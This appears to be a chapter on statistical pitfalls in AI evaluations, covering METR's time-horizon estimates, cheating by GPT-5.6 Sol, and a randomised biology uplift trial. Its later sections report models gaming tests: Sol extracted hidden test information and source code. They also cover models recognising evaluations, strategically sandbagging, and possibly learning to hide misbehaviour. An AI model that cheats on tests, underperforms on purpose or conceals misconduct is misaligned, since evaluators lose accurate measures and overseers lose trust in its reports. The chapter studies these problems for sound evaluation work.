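In March 2026, METR published a note on how far its results depended on its own assumptions. It had just corrected a mistake in its analysis. Its software had been subtracting $\beta^2$ from ten times the sum above and maximising the result, rather than maximising the sum itself. The $\beta^2$ term is a penalty, called regularisation, which pulled every slope towards zero and made the curves too shallow. On 3 March, METR replaced the factor of ten with 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

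The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. The earlier curves were too shallow, so they crossed 50% too late for strong models, which overstated their horizons, and too early for weak models, which fail most tasks.

Failures on easy tasks can flatten a curve in the same way. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a task and the model fails, that run lowers the sum by −ln 0.001, or 6.9. A failure at a predicted 50% lowers it by only 0.7, so the first failure affects the fit as much as ten of the second kind. The software will therefore fit a curve that predicts a few more failures on short tasks, even if it matches the results on long tasks less well.

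METR demonstrated the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is better than the real one, but its estimated horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours, because the curve was steeper. The two curves cross at tasks of five to six hours, where both predict about 60% success. The steeper curve predicts more success on shorter tasks and less on longer ones.

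Because the curve has only two parameters, the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. The product of the 80% and 20% horizons always equals $h^2$, even though the suite contains no tasks near the 20% horizon of Opus 4.6. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that improving on very hard tasks can shorten a model's 80% horizon. METR thought a flexible curve that can only fall would be better, but had wanted a method that was easy to understand.

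### Other curves

METR tried about ten alternatives. One version caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Another minimises squared errors, so that failing a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts about four times as much as failing one at 50%, instead of ten times. Others replace the logistic curve with a smooth line through the observed success rates. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon.

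To compare the methods, METR fitted each curve without one family of tasks, used it to predict the results on that family, and repeated this for every family. A logistic curve with the same slope for all AI models gave the most accurate predictions. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. With the shared slope, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 8 hours and 20 minutes.

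There is thus a good case that the headline figure was too high. But these tests measure how well a curve predicts results on the suite's tasks, most of which are much shorter than 12 hours. The curve that predicts those results best could still be wrong about longer tasks.

### Removing the public tasks

METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Developers could have trained on the published tasks, so METR recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

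Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Contamination could explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did very well on similar optimisation tasks in Anthropic's own tests. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

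### Errors in the human times

METR also estimated how accurate its human times are, using tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length. By the same calculation, averaging four successful attempts reduces this to a factor of about 1.6. When METR had to estimate a length without a successful attempt, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4.

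Such errors don't simply cancel out. Some tasks have the longest recorded times partly because someone overestimated them, and a model that solves a "20-hour" task that really takes 10 hours gets credit for 20. Random errors in the lengths also weaken the relationship between length and success. This flattens the curve, which, as before, raises the strongest models' 50% horizons and lowers 80% horizons.

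As a simple check, METR counted every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%, but some stayed above 8 hours, so a few tasks with badly overestimated lengths can't be the only reason for the long horizons.

A more ambitious method is SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the human times, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. METR took the natural logarithm of each task's length and added random noise with variance

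$$\lambda\times\frac{0.78^2}{n}\quad\text{or}\quad\lambda\times1.05^2$$

The first expression is for tasks with *n* successful human attempts, and the second is for tasks with estimated lengths. (METR left the shortest tasks unchanged, because it had timed them differently.) When $\lambda$ is 1, the added noise has the same variance as the noise METR thinks is already there. For each of several values of $\lambda$, METR made 200 noisy copies of the data, calculated the horizons and fitted the curve

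$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)}=e^{c\lambda}$$

The real data correspond to $\lambda=0$, and data without any noise would correspond to $\lambda=-1$. The corrected horizon is therefore $h(0)\,e^{-c}$.

For Opus 4.6, the correction was −36%, which gives a horizon of 7 hours and 38 minutes. This implies that *c* was about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance lengthened the horizon by 56% on average. The 95% range across individual noisy copies was from no change to a 150% increase. METR couldn't rule out a true correction anywhere between 0 and −60%.

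SIMEX also brought the curves' horizon estimates closer together. Before the correction, the shared-slope curve gave about 8 hours 20 minutes and the standard curve gave 12 hours. Afterwards, they gave 7 hours 51 minutes and 7 hours 38 minutes. The curves had apparently disagreed partly because some are more sensitive than others to errors in task lengths.

### Which choices matter most

The table shows what METR's choices do to the estimates for Opus 4.6. Some of the 80% horizons follow from percentages in METR's note.

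| Analysis | 50% horizon | Change | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method since 3 March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | | about 1 h 10 min |
| With the regularisation mistake | 14 h 30 min | +21% | about 1 h |
| All runs on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h | −25% | over 2 h |
| Same slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | −30% | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% | about 50 min |
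| SIMEX correction | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, with SIMEX | 5 h 20 min | −55% | 1 h 1 min |
| Bootstrap interval | 5.3 to 66 h | −56% to +450% | |

Each alternative analysis, applied on its own, gave a result inside the bootstrap interval. Ignoring the family weights or leaving out the shortest tasks changed the results by less than 10%. METR concludes that the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

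The last two rows, however, show that the choices can add up. Restricting the analysis to private tasks and correcting for noise puts the estimate at the bottom of the interval, and two of the other curves METR tried with both changes gave slightly less than 5.3 hours. Resampling tasks should raise the estimate about as often as it lowers it, but nearly all of these changes to the analysis lower it.

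### Comparing two horizons

The ratio between two models' horizons can be more certain than either horizon because, as on GPQA Diamond, both models attempt the same tasks and part of the error cancels. If METR's contractors took twice as long as typical professionals, both horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but their ratio would still be correct.

The formula for paired comparisons also works here, with the logarithms of the horizons in place of the scores. Suppose two models' horizons each have an interval that extends by a factor of 2 in both directions. If the errors were independent, the interval for the ratio would extend by a factor of 2.7, and a twofold difference between the horizons wouldn't be significant. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the factor would be only 1.5, and the same difference would be significant.

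METR runs its bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals don't show how strongly the errors in two models' horizons are correlated. To find out, evaluators would draw one set of tasks, calculate both horizons from it, record their ratio, and repeat.

Comparing two models on the same tasks can still be unreliable, because it doesn't cancel an advantage that one model has on a few of those tasks. Lee reports that Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon, twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. If the horizon of GPT-5.2 changed as little as most models' did, the ratio dropped to roughly 1.2.

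### How fast horizons double

To estimate the speed of progress, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

$$\log_2 h_j=a+b\,D_j$$

$D_j$ is the release date of model *j* in years. The slope *b* is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 12/*b* months.

METR originally estimated that time horizons double about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the January 2026 suite, estimates that they grew about threefold per year before 2024 and have recently grown about tenfold per year, which is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months.

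If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor. This changes *a* but not *b*, so the doubling time is still correct even if the error makes individual horizons useless. An error that affects only the strongest models does change the doubling time. Suppose horizons appear to double six times in two years, or once every four months. If the first horizon is correct but the last should be 36% shorter, as in the SIMEX estimate for Opus 4.6, there were about 5.4 doublings, and the doubling time is about four and a half months.

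An independent reanalysis supports this distinction between levels and trends. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) treats the human times as uncertain. It accounts for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts, and estimated task lengths. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The horizons themselves were much less stable. Random uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is close to METR's own estimate of the variation between attempts, a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 2.2.

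METR estimates how long a task takes people from successful attempts only, which leaves out the people who found the task hardest. If two people finish a task in 2 and 4.5 hours and two others give up after 6, METR's method gives 3 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. But half the group would have needed more than 6 hours or never finished, so 3 hours is too short for a typical member. Taking failed human attempts into account lengthened the time horizons by 28 to 47%.

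This correction goes in the opposite direction to SIMEX. Applying both to Opus 4.6 would give about 10 or 11 hours, close to METR's original figure. The calculation is rough because the two analyses handle the same human times differently, but it is a reason not to assume the real horizon is much shorter than 12 hours.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, which would bias the doubling time. If it did, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and METR would have underestimated the speed of progress. For example, if each doubling of a task's true length adds only 0.9 doublings to its recorded length, a measured doubling time of 4 months would mean a true one of 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

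The past doubling time is not enough to predict future time horizons. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models of the trend to the same data. These models predicted held-out results about equally well and agreed about the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. METR defends its exponential trend by arguing that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of AI models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also sees no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would require.

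Even if the trend is exponential, forecasts depend on the period used to estimate it. A 12-hour horizon would grow to 39 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months, and to 120 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. By comparison, a twofold error in today's horizon would shift the date at which a model reaches any given horizon by just one doubling time.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

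Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but thought the approach had a flawed premise. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to measuring a task's difficulty for an AI model by the time a person needs to do it. In its note, METR also calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty, and lists it and the choice of tasks as the two biggest sources of uncertainty.

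Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested the relationship on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used an item-response model. In place of METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, they allowed a flexible curve *f*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_j-\beta\theta_i\qquad\qquad\theta_i=f(\log_2 t_i)+\text{family effect}+\text{task effect}$$

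Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI model *j* and $\theta_i$ is the difficulty of task *i*. The two extra effects let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and let tasks in the same family resemble each other. Like Luettgau and colleagues, they modelled repeated runs with a beta-binomial distribution.

Over the suite as a whole, the time people need for a task was a good predictor of how difficult it is for AI models. But tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

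Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the flexible curve was an improvement by dividing the families into five groups and predicting the results for each group from the other four. Their model did better than METR's shared-slope version on all 12 measures of accuracy. The gain came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The flat region has much less influence on the estimates for recent models with horizons of many hours.

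Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their estimates of ability, $\alpha_j$, were almost identical to METR's horizons after rescaling, so METR's chart may be a good measure of how models' ability on these tasks has grown, even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

The relationship between how long a task takes humans and whether AI systems succeed at it may not hold outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR in which human time was a poor predictor of success on questions about videos. They also cite a 2026 study that found the same for a wide range of economically useful tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons.

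In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. METR says most of its contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they are not typical programmers. It also warns that they came to each task without background knowledge, so an employee who already knew the project would probably be faster. Both points affect the meaning of "12 hours" more than they affect the trend, provided the same kind of people attempted the short and long tasks.

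Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic. METR agrees that they are tidier than most jobs, since software can mark them and they don't require working with other people. It has also found that models do worse on messier tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google are far shorter.

Marcus returned to the subject in May 2026, when Mythos Preview reached the top of the suite. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that succeeding half the time is a low standard and that the suite still had plenty of room to measure 80% or 95% reliability. He is right that the suite contains tasks of the relevant lengths, but METR's two-parameter curve makes poor use of them because its 80% horizon also depends on results at the top of the suite.

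METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more short tasks, and the result would be very sensitive to broken tasks. If 1% of the short tasks had faulty marking that rejected every solution, even a perfect model would score only 99%.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR responded to the saturation of its suite with a new evaluation on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results for public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. They add in the rest of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

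Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on METR's update to its time horizon plot. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding.

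The intervals are wide mainly because strong models fail few of the existing tasks. Longer tasks address this, but the time humans need for them is harder to measure. Few people will spend weeks on a test task, so evaluators must rely more on estimates. If these are as noisy as the estimates in Time Horizon 1.1, a task estimated at 100 hours has an 80% chance of taking between about 26 and 380 hours.

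Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that the relationship between human time and difficulty might not hold for tasks longer than the existing ones. Suppose that above 30 hours, each doubling of human time adds only half as much difficulty for AI models as it does below 30 hours. If successive models improved at a constant rate, their time horizons would then appear to double twice as fast once they passed 30 hours. To distinguish this from a real acceleration, evaluators can estimate the difficulty of the new tasks from the models' results and plot it against human time, as Nguyen and Fithian did for the old suite.

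## Cheating in the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

To estimate a time horizon, METR has to decide which runs count as successes. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1 and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) gave three estimates of the model's 50% horizon:

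| How METR scored detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. The confidence intervals don't account for this choice, and the second estimate lies well outside the first interval.

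METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. All of them depend on which runs it identified as cheating. The highest value is at least nine times as long as the longest task in the suite. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the second interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

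METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

### What METR counted as cheating

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR believes the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

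OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited written reasoning, which can show whether a model meant to break a rule. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions automated monitors that look for cheating and deliberate underperformance. In its post on Sol, METR doesn't explain how it detected the cheating, how many runs were affected or how many cases it might have missed.

Other evaluators define cheating differently. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which reviews 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks, counts a pass as cheating only if the record shows that the agent knowingly used a specific way around the test or misrepresented its work, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. The record doesn't have to show knowledge if the act is deceptive in itself. Other undeserved passes go into a separate category. METR's definition doesn't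 mention intent, so the two methods could classify the same run differently.

### What each rule estimates

If cheating counts as failure, the score estimates how often a model solves tasks within the rules when it could break them. This estimate is useful to an employer who would reject work done by cheating. But it understates the model's ability if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved without cheating.

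If cheating counts as success, the result estimates how often the model gets a passing mark by any means. That depends on both the model's skill and how well the tasks are protected against cheating.

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated is meant to estimate how well it would do if it couldn't cheat, which is probably what most readers mean by its ability. This works only if the remaining runs are representative of the discarded ones.

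Suppose a model makes 100 runs on short tasks and 100 on long ones. Without cheating, it would succeed in 90 of the short runs and 20 of the long ones, or 55% overall. But it cheats in 10 short runs and 60 long ones. All 70 cheating runs pass, and the evaluators detect all of them.

If the model cheats whether or not it could have solved the task, discarding the cheating runs leaves 90 short runs with 81 successes and 40 long runs with 8 successes. The overall success rate is then 89 out of 130, or 68.5%, which is too high because most of the discarded runs were on long tasks. The evaluators can correct this by averaging the success rates for short tasks (90%) and long tasks (20%), which gives 55%.

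But a model may well cheat because it is stuck. If it cheats only in runs that it would otherwise have failed, all 110 honest successes remain, and discarding the cheating runs gives a success rate of 110 out of 130, or 84.6%. Averaging the two groups no longer solves the problem, because it gives 75%.

| Rule | Cheats whether or not it could succeed honestly | Cheats only when it would have failed |
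|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure | 44.5% | 55% |
| Runs discarded | 68.5% | 84.6% |
| Runs discarded, short and long tasks averaged | 55% | 75% |
| Cheating counts as success | 79.5% | 90% |
| Correct value | 55% | 55% |

METR's standard rule is exactly right in the second case, so it is a sensible default if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. Nobody can confirm that they do from the runs, because a run that involved cheating doesn't show how an honest attempt would have ended.

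METR's curve relates success to task length, so it works much like averaging the short and long tasks separately. This can correct for cheating being more common on long tasks, as long as some honest runs on them remain. But if Sol cheated when it was stuck, the curve can't correct for that, and the 71-hour estimate is probably too high.

### Cheating that nobody detects

The example assumed perfect detection. If evaluators flag a share *d* of all runs as cheating, and they miss a share *m* of the cheating, then the share of all runs with undetected cheating is

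$$u=d\times\frac{m}{1-m}$$

In the second case above, the model cheats in 35% of runs. If evaluators catch 80% of the cheating, they will flag 28% of all runs and count the other 7% as successes, so under METR's rule the model will score 62% instead of 55%. If they catch only half, it will score 72.5%.

The evaluators know *d* but not *m*, and more runs won't reveal *m*. False alarms cause the opposite error by turning honest successes into failures. A few such mistakes on the longest tasks can change a time horizon a great deal, so even 11.3 hours is not a firm lower limit for Sol.

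### How medical trials handle the same problem

Patients often leave a medical trial because the treatment isn't working or makes them ill. Counting only those who stay can make a useless drug look effective. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of a result being missing depends on what it would have been. Trials of ways to quit smoking commonly count participants who drop out as still smoking, much as METR counts cheating as failure.

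A cheating run still has a result, so it is less like missing data than like a patient in a trial of a pain treatment who also takes an extra painkiller. Under ICH E9(R1), the international guidance for drug trials, this is an intercurrent event, and researchers should decide beforehand what they want to estimate. They can count the extra painkiller as a failure of the treatment, use the patient's pain score regardless, or estimate what the score would have been without the painkiller. The equivalent options for a cheating run are to count it as a failure, count it as a success, or estimate how well the model would have done without cheating.

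The last option requires assumptions about something that didn't happen. Trial statisticians therefore repeat the analysis with less favourable assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. For Sol, the conclusion changes so much that METR couldn't settle on an estimate.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can also distort a measurement without cheating, by behaving differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This particularly affects tests of how a model tends to behave. If a model conceals a mistake in 5% of real tasks but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests, evaluators will underestimate the problem by a factor of five, however many tests they run.

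Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The score, called the AUC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats.

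Newer models may be better at recognizing tests. The researchers asked the models directly, so their result doesn't show how often a model notices a test without being asked, or whether noticing changes what it does. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but didn't report how often it occurred or how it affected the time horizon.

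### When a model performs below its ability

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. METR warned in February 2026 that capable models may limit their performance. Better tools and extra tokens correct for poor elicitation, but they may not help if the model is holding back.

*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen et al., 2024) tested for strategic underperformance by giving models multiplication problems along with documents describing the consequences of their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when the documents gave it a reason to do well, and 34% when they indicated that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. This shows that a model can underperform strategically, but the situation was artificial, so we can infer little from it about how common this is in ordinary tests.

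Deliberate underperformance can also be hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably identify those models. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but sometimes improved the normal ones too. An improvement after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was deliberately underperforming.

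### Reading transcripts and repairing tasks

Evaluators usually start by reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during each run. There can be thousands of them, so evaluators often use a language model to search for suspicious runs first, but this finds only what that model can detect. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* also covers only runs that passed, so its method couldn't reveal a model that failed on purpose.

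To estimate how much cheating the judge misses, experts can read a random sample of the passes it didn't flag. If they read 59 and find no cheating, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of cheating among unflagged passes is 5%. They should sample long tasks separately, because the rate could be high on those even if it is low overall. The bound is valid only if the experts can recognise cheating.

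Researchers can also test a detector on tasks where they know whether a model cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes test environments with built-in opportunities to cheat, where software can check automatically whether a model took them. The tasks in *BAITBENCH* (2026) contain a shortcut that works on the public part of a dataset but not on a held-out part, so a large gap between the two scores suggests that the model used the shortcut. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines difficult assignments in mathematics, coding and other fields with chances to cheat. A detector that catches cheating on planted opportunities may still miss it when models find their own.

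Repairing the tasks removes known ways to cheat. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Poolside, describes weaknesses in all four agentic benchmarks Poolside used. Models could find solutions in a project's stored history or by searching the web. Poolside removed the leaked history and sent its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. It then checked all its runs with an AI judge and some manual review, and found no significant cheating. But the judge checked only for these strategies, and Poolside was evaluating its own models.

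Evaluators can also tell models more clearly not to cheat. *BAITBENCH* cites a 2025 finding by Von Arx and colleagues that such prompts reduced cheating only in narrow settings.

METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents itself. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to hide it. METR supports OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since penalising bad intentions there could teach a model to conceal them.

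### Choosing a rule and publishing the alternatives

Evaluators who state their scoring rule before testing can't later pick the rule that gives the result they prefer. METR already had a standard rule when it tested Sol. But a rule chosen in advance can measure the wrong quantity, and evaluators still have to judge borderline cases after seeing the runs.

They can also publish the result under every rule, as METR did. For an ordinary percentage score, counting cheating first as failure and then as success gives a lower and an upper limit on honest performance, if detection is accurate. In the invented example, the limits are 44.5% and 79.5% in one case and 55% and 90% in the other, and both ranges include the correct 55%. Time horizons aren't guaranteed to stay within such limits, because extra successes on short tasks can shorten them, as in METR's test with the Opus 4.6 data.

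OpenAI's launch results for Sol show that a small amount of cheating could change a comparison between models. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI led with a score of 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.0 for GPT-5.5, while Sol's system card acknowledged that it had cheated on some tasks. If this version also has fewer than 100 tasks, each task is worth more than 1 point, and Sol would lose its 0.8-point lead if it had passed just one task by cheating in every run and those passes were not counted.

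## Randomised trials of people working with AI

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol working alone. Other claims about AI concern what people can do with a model's help, such as whether a beginner could make a virus or a programmer would finish sooner. Researchers call the improvement due to the model "uplift". Measuring it requires comparing people doing the same kind of work with and without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks. Together the tasks resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. A statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic,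 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

Random assignment means that the groups differed in talent and motivation only by chance. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who was in which group.

The researchers had chosen a primary endpoint, the outcome that would answer their main question, before the trial began. It was completing all three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers also compared success rates on each task:

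| Outcome | Difference with language models | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | −1.4 points | −9.9 to +6.9 | 0.76 |
| Cell culture (core) | +13.6 points | −1.8 to +28.1 | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | −2.8 points | −14.9 to +9.2 | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | +6.3 points | −5.2 to +17.8 | 0.19 |
| Pipetting | +4.2 points | −8.6 to +16.9 | 0.33 |
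| RNA quantification | +3.8 points | −5.6 to +13.4 | 0.29 |

The p-values are one-sided, so they count only results at least as favourable to the language models as the observed one.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on the primary endpoint because only nine people reached it. With five successes in the internet group, the other group would have needed 13 for a p-value below 0.05. Twelve successes would have been more than twice the internet group's rate but still not statistically significant.

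The approximate formula for the smallest difference that a trial can detect with 80% power is similar to the one for benchmarks. If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each group has *n* people, it is

$$p_2-p_1=2.8\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With a base rate of 6.6% and 76 people per group, $p_2$ is about 22%. Language models would therefore have had to more than triple the success rate for the trial to have a good chance of detecting their effect. The formula is for a two-sided test, but the one-sided exact test the researchers used requires about the same increase.

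Hong and colleagues had planned for a much higher base rate. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to succeed, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks were much harder than their pilot tests and expert advisers had suggested. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power would take about 320 people per group.

### What the trial could rule out

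Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two treatments work about equally well. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then count the treatments as equivalent if they can reject, at the 5% level, both a true difference as large as the margin in one direction and one as large in the other. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on both sides.

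Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit, so they set no equivalence margin. Their method for calculating intervals gives a 90% interval of −8.3 to +5.4 points for the primary endpoint. The trial would therefore have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points and failed one with a margin of 5.

A margin of 10 points may be too generous, because adding 10 points to a base rate of 6.6% multiplies it by two and a half. The trial's 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models doubling the success rate or halving it. The right margin depends on how much extra risk a developer or government would accept. Researchers need to set it before they see the data, so that they can't choose 9 points because they know the interval reached −8.3.

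A trial with little chance of detecting a doubling can still exclude an increase of 10 points. Power describes what a trial is likely to detect before it starts, but once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects remain plausible. In this trial, the group with language models happened to do slightly worse, which moved the whole interval down.

### Results chosen in advance and results found later

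Researchers who measure many outcomes will probably find a "significant" one by chance. If they pre-register their primary endpoint, as Hong and colleagues did, they can't promote whichever outcome looks best. Hong and colleagues later replaced the planned significance test with one better suited to rare successes and, after the trial ended, lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original value. They made both changes before they learned which group each participant was in, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour either group.

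Whether the cell culture result is statistically significant depends on which participants the analysis includes. Among all participants, 68.8% of those with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025).

Analysing all participants is safer because it keeps the groups as they were randomised. People who stop attending may differ between the groups, for instance if frustrated participants are more likely to quit when they have no AI help. In this trial almost equal numbers left each group, so any bias is probably small. But cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Holm's correction would raise the smaller p-value to 0.10.

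Participants with language models also tended to get further, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because each step in a task depends on earlier ones, as in AISI's simulated network attacks. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81 to 96% that language models helped, depending on the task.

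### How to read "1.4 times"

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian regression. They estimated that language models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the primary endpoint's confidence interval only by coincidence.)

The interval includes both a 25% reduction in success and an increase of more than 150%. If the statistical model is right, the probability that language models help on such a task is 85.5%. This is some evidence of a benefit, but "AI made novices 1.4 times as successful" would be a misleading summary. As in Kuhn and Couch's example, 85.5% sounds more conclusive than the evidence is, since it corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.145.

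The Bayesian model also estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The two differ because the model uses partial pooling, as HiBayES does, and there were so few successes on the core sequence that results on the other tasks strongly influence the estimate.

Pooling makes sense if language models help to a similar degree on all the tasks. The participants' chats give some reason to doubt this. People got usable instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. With only five tasks, the data can't show much about how the effect varies between tasks.

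Hong and colleagues chose this regression after the low success rates had become a problem. They tried four versions and selected one by how well it predicted left-out data. All four gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the choice of version matters less than the decision to pool. The result is best treated as a hypothesis for a larger trial to test.

### Computer tasks and laboratory tasks

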